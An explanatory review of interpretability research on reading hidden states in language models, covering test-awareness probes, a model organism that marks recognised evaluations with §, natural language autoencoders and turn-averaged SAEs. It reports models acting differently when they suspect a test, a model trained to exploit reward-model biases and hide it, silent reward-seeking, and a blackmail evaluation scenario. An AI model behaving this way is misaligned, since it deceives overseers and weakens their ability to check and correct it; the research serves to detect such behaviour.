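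The same study found that a model can contain this information without being able to report it. The researchers reworded questions about whether a prompt was a test until the model answered them worse than chance. A probe trained only on the original questions still had an *AUC* of at least 0.98 on the reworded ones. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random non-test prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the probe may have recognised the style of test questions rather than a belief that the model acts on.

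If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, removing the suspicion should make it behave worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on a test of whether models favour their own survival. Steering Qwen3-30B-Thinking's test awareness in one direction lowered its self-preservation score from 33.2% to 22.4%, and steering it in the other direction lowered the score to 27.0%. Suppressing test awareness did not reveal any hidden self-preservation. Because both directions lowered the score, some of the change probably came from disturbing the model, though the scores also varied a lot between runs.

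It is also unclear how specific these directions are. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised test awareness about as much as steering it with features for scheming. And a model might notice the steering and reasonably take it as a sign that it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to detect injected vectors. The best one detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms, although detecting a vector did not help the models resist it.

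None of this work measures how much a steering vector changes the next token compared with later ones.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To check a readout of test awareness, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a *model organism*, a model trained to have a particular property so that people can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to do the same, but it also discussed the sign and the test at length in its reasoning. Further training on edited examples removed most of that discussion, and the model still added the sign.

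How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told about its situation. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5.0% of answers. Telling the model in the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, and telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to zero. Activation steering had a weaker effect, raising the rate to 40.8% when steering towards evaluation and lowering it to 0.2% when steering away. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, and steering away from evaluation lowered this only to 90.6%.

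Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations before the model wrote it. They used linear probes, the Jacobian lens and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all three from the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. Prediction worked best from activations just before the reasoning began. The table shows the AUC at that position for the best version of each method.

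| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these modest scores are probably too high, because they belong to the best of ten probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts, and the researchers used the same scores to pick the best. The BBH results are particularly doubtful, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

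However, the readouts may be only partly to blame. The sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. Across 3,176 prompts, it correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (0.42) but not with its remarks that the requester intended to test it (−0.09). In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the sign was rare even when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. The sign hardly captures the kind of suspicion that the password-folder agent had.

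The sign also doesn't show when the model recognised the test. The model may have done so only partway through its reasoning, so an earlier readout would have had nothing to detect. In that case probes should do better later in the reasoning, but on real conversations and on Triggers they did worse. The model might store its recognition at a few positions and look it up when it writes the answer, leaving little trace of it in most states in between.

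This model would be a good subject for measuring both effects. Researchers could suppress the evaluation direction only at the last position of the prompt, measure the change in the prediction for the first word of the reasoning, and then count how often the sign appears in the answer. The steering results give only the rate of the sign over whole answers.

### Describing an activation in sentences

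Probes and oracles can answer only the questions that researchers think to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it. It does not see the text that produced the activation.
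2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The score is

*share explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)*

This score does not require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the description turned into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variation in activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

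Two parts of this training could make an NLA overlook computation that serves only later text. Claude wrote the summaries under instructions to list whatever mattered most for predicting the next tokens, so the NLA's descriptions may have kept that emphasis. The score also rewards describing whatever makes up most of the activation, so omitting a belief that occupies only a small part of it would lower the score very little, even if that belief determined a later choice.

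NLAs can nevertheless find plans. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the model's state at the line break only. The model's next line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

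This worked about half the time, and some results were odd. Overwriting the state with the rebuilt one, instead of adding the difference, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

In the published example, the first five words are the same in both lines. Earlier planning experiments often changed the first word as well, so this example comes closer to showing a plan that affects only later text. But a sampled word can stay the same while its probability changes a lot, and the researchers do not report the probabilities.

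### Changing what Claude believes about a reward

Another experiment changed Opus 4.6's belief about its situation through a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for a random odd number, the model almost always answered with an even one and never mentioned the reward. NLA descriptions showed that it represented both the reward and a suspicion that its behaviour was being tested.

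The researchers edited the descriptions at the last character of the reward code to mention a penalty instead of a reward. They steered the model at that position alone, using the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd answers more often than when steered with a random vector. The prompt supplied all the text between the edited position and the answer, so only the cache could have carried the effect. The edit changed the belief about the reward without inserting an answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a particular number.

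This is good evidence that a model can use an earlier representation of its situation to make a later choice, but the result is fragile and comes from a toy problem. Small changes to the prompt affected whether Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The prompt also stated the reward, whereas an agent has to infer from scattered clues that it is in a test. The researchers did not measure how the edit affected the prediction at the position they edited, though the model never uses that prediction.

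Two other cases suggest how such states can last. In one, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

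In the other case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote in it. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They did not edit this belief, so its effect on the choice of language is likely but untested.

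### Plausible descriptions can be wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6. They described the states at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged a transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

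The researchers had no record of the model's real beliefs to compare with these rates, so they checked whether the rates moved in the right direction. The rates rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rates fell or stayed the same. NLAs therefore probably detect something related to the belief, but these results do not show that the belief changed the model's behaviour. In one evaluation, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it can use this for blackmail. Claude declined, and the NLA descriptions included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To find out whether Claude declined because of this suspicion, researchers would have to suppress the suspicion and count how often the model resorts to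 blackmail.

The method also missed awareness that the model stated outright. In the blackmail evaluation, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark did not express any awareness of being tested.

The main objection to NLAs is that a description can be plausible but wrong. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can add details that usually accompany the information it finds. For the carrot couplet, it referred to a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Such inventions were common, and further training did not make them rarer.

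Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. All these checks used claims about the text, which can be verified by reading it. The results may not carry over to claims about what the model believes, which matter most here. Running an NLA on the model organism with the § sign would partly test this.

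Looking for states that might matter at any time also takes a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### Searching for an objective that training put there

Researchers who train an objective into a model know what an audit should find. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and access to the training data was crucial.

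Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents, using a version of the model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a reluctance to advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

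Agents that could talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. Agents could use them to find an individual habit, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected the habits. NLAs helped agents explain the habits they had found, but not find significantly more of them. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented study almost at once, and an NLA did not help. When they could search all the training data, they looked mainly in the data from later training, and an NLA raised their success rate.

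The results depended heavily on token position and layer. An NLA trained just below the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, before the model had written anything. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits but not reward models. This is consistent with the model representing its general aim in the middle layers and turning it into specific choices higher up, but a comparison of two layers is weak evidence for that.

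The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. When the verbaliser mentions reward-model bias, it may be drawing on that knowledge more than on the activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants to discover the objective by any means, but it considerably weakens the evidence that the state at the start of the reply contains the objective. The audit also did not change that state, so it did not test the state's effect on either the reply's first word or later text.

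### Averaging over a whole reply

A goal that influences a whole reply may be too faint to notice at any single token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, therefore average the residual stream over one *turn*, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant. They then train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite this average as a sum of features:

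*turn average = sum of the states at every token in the turn / number of tokens*

Suppose an aim adds 0.3 to some direction at each of 100 tokens, while the words themselves add random amounts of about 1, positive or negative. At any one token, the 0.3 is too small to distinguish from the random amounts. Averaging over all 100 tokens mostly cancels the random amounts, leaving about 0.1, so the 0.3 stands out.

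Der and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one reply, the model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest ordinary features indicated only digits and numerical reasoning. Another language model judged that the turn-averaged features described a turn more completely than the four alternatives in 87.9% of comparisons. They were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 73.9% accuracy against 95.0% for the best ordinary features, because averaging removes the details that make a text distinctive.

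Averaging also makes attribution graphs of long conversations manageable. In one 14-turn conversation, the model went from refusing requests to endlessly repeating itself. The pruned graph had about 1,300 nodes. Tracing the repetition back through it led to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. Tracing the repetition through a graph of ordinary features led to unrelated ones, such as features for chemical names.

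To test the graphs, the researchers strengthened a feature throughout one turn and measured how the features it was supposed to influence responded. The responses agreed well with the graphs on average, but less well for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones, and less well in longer conversations. These experiments show effects on later internal states, but the researchers did not measure whether the text changed. Because they edited every token of the turn, they also can't separate the feature's effect on the next token from its later effect.

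The method works best for something that persists, like a tone or the sales assistant's aim. It would probably miss a state that the model stores once and uses later. In the 100-token example, a value of 3 at a single position would add only 0.03 to the average, less than the 0.1 left over from the words.
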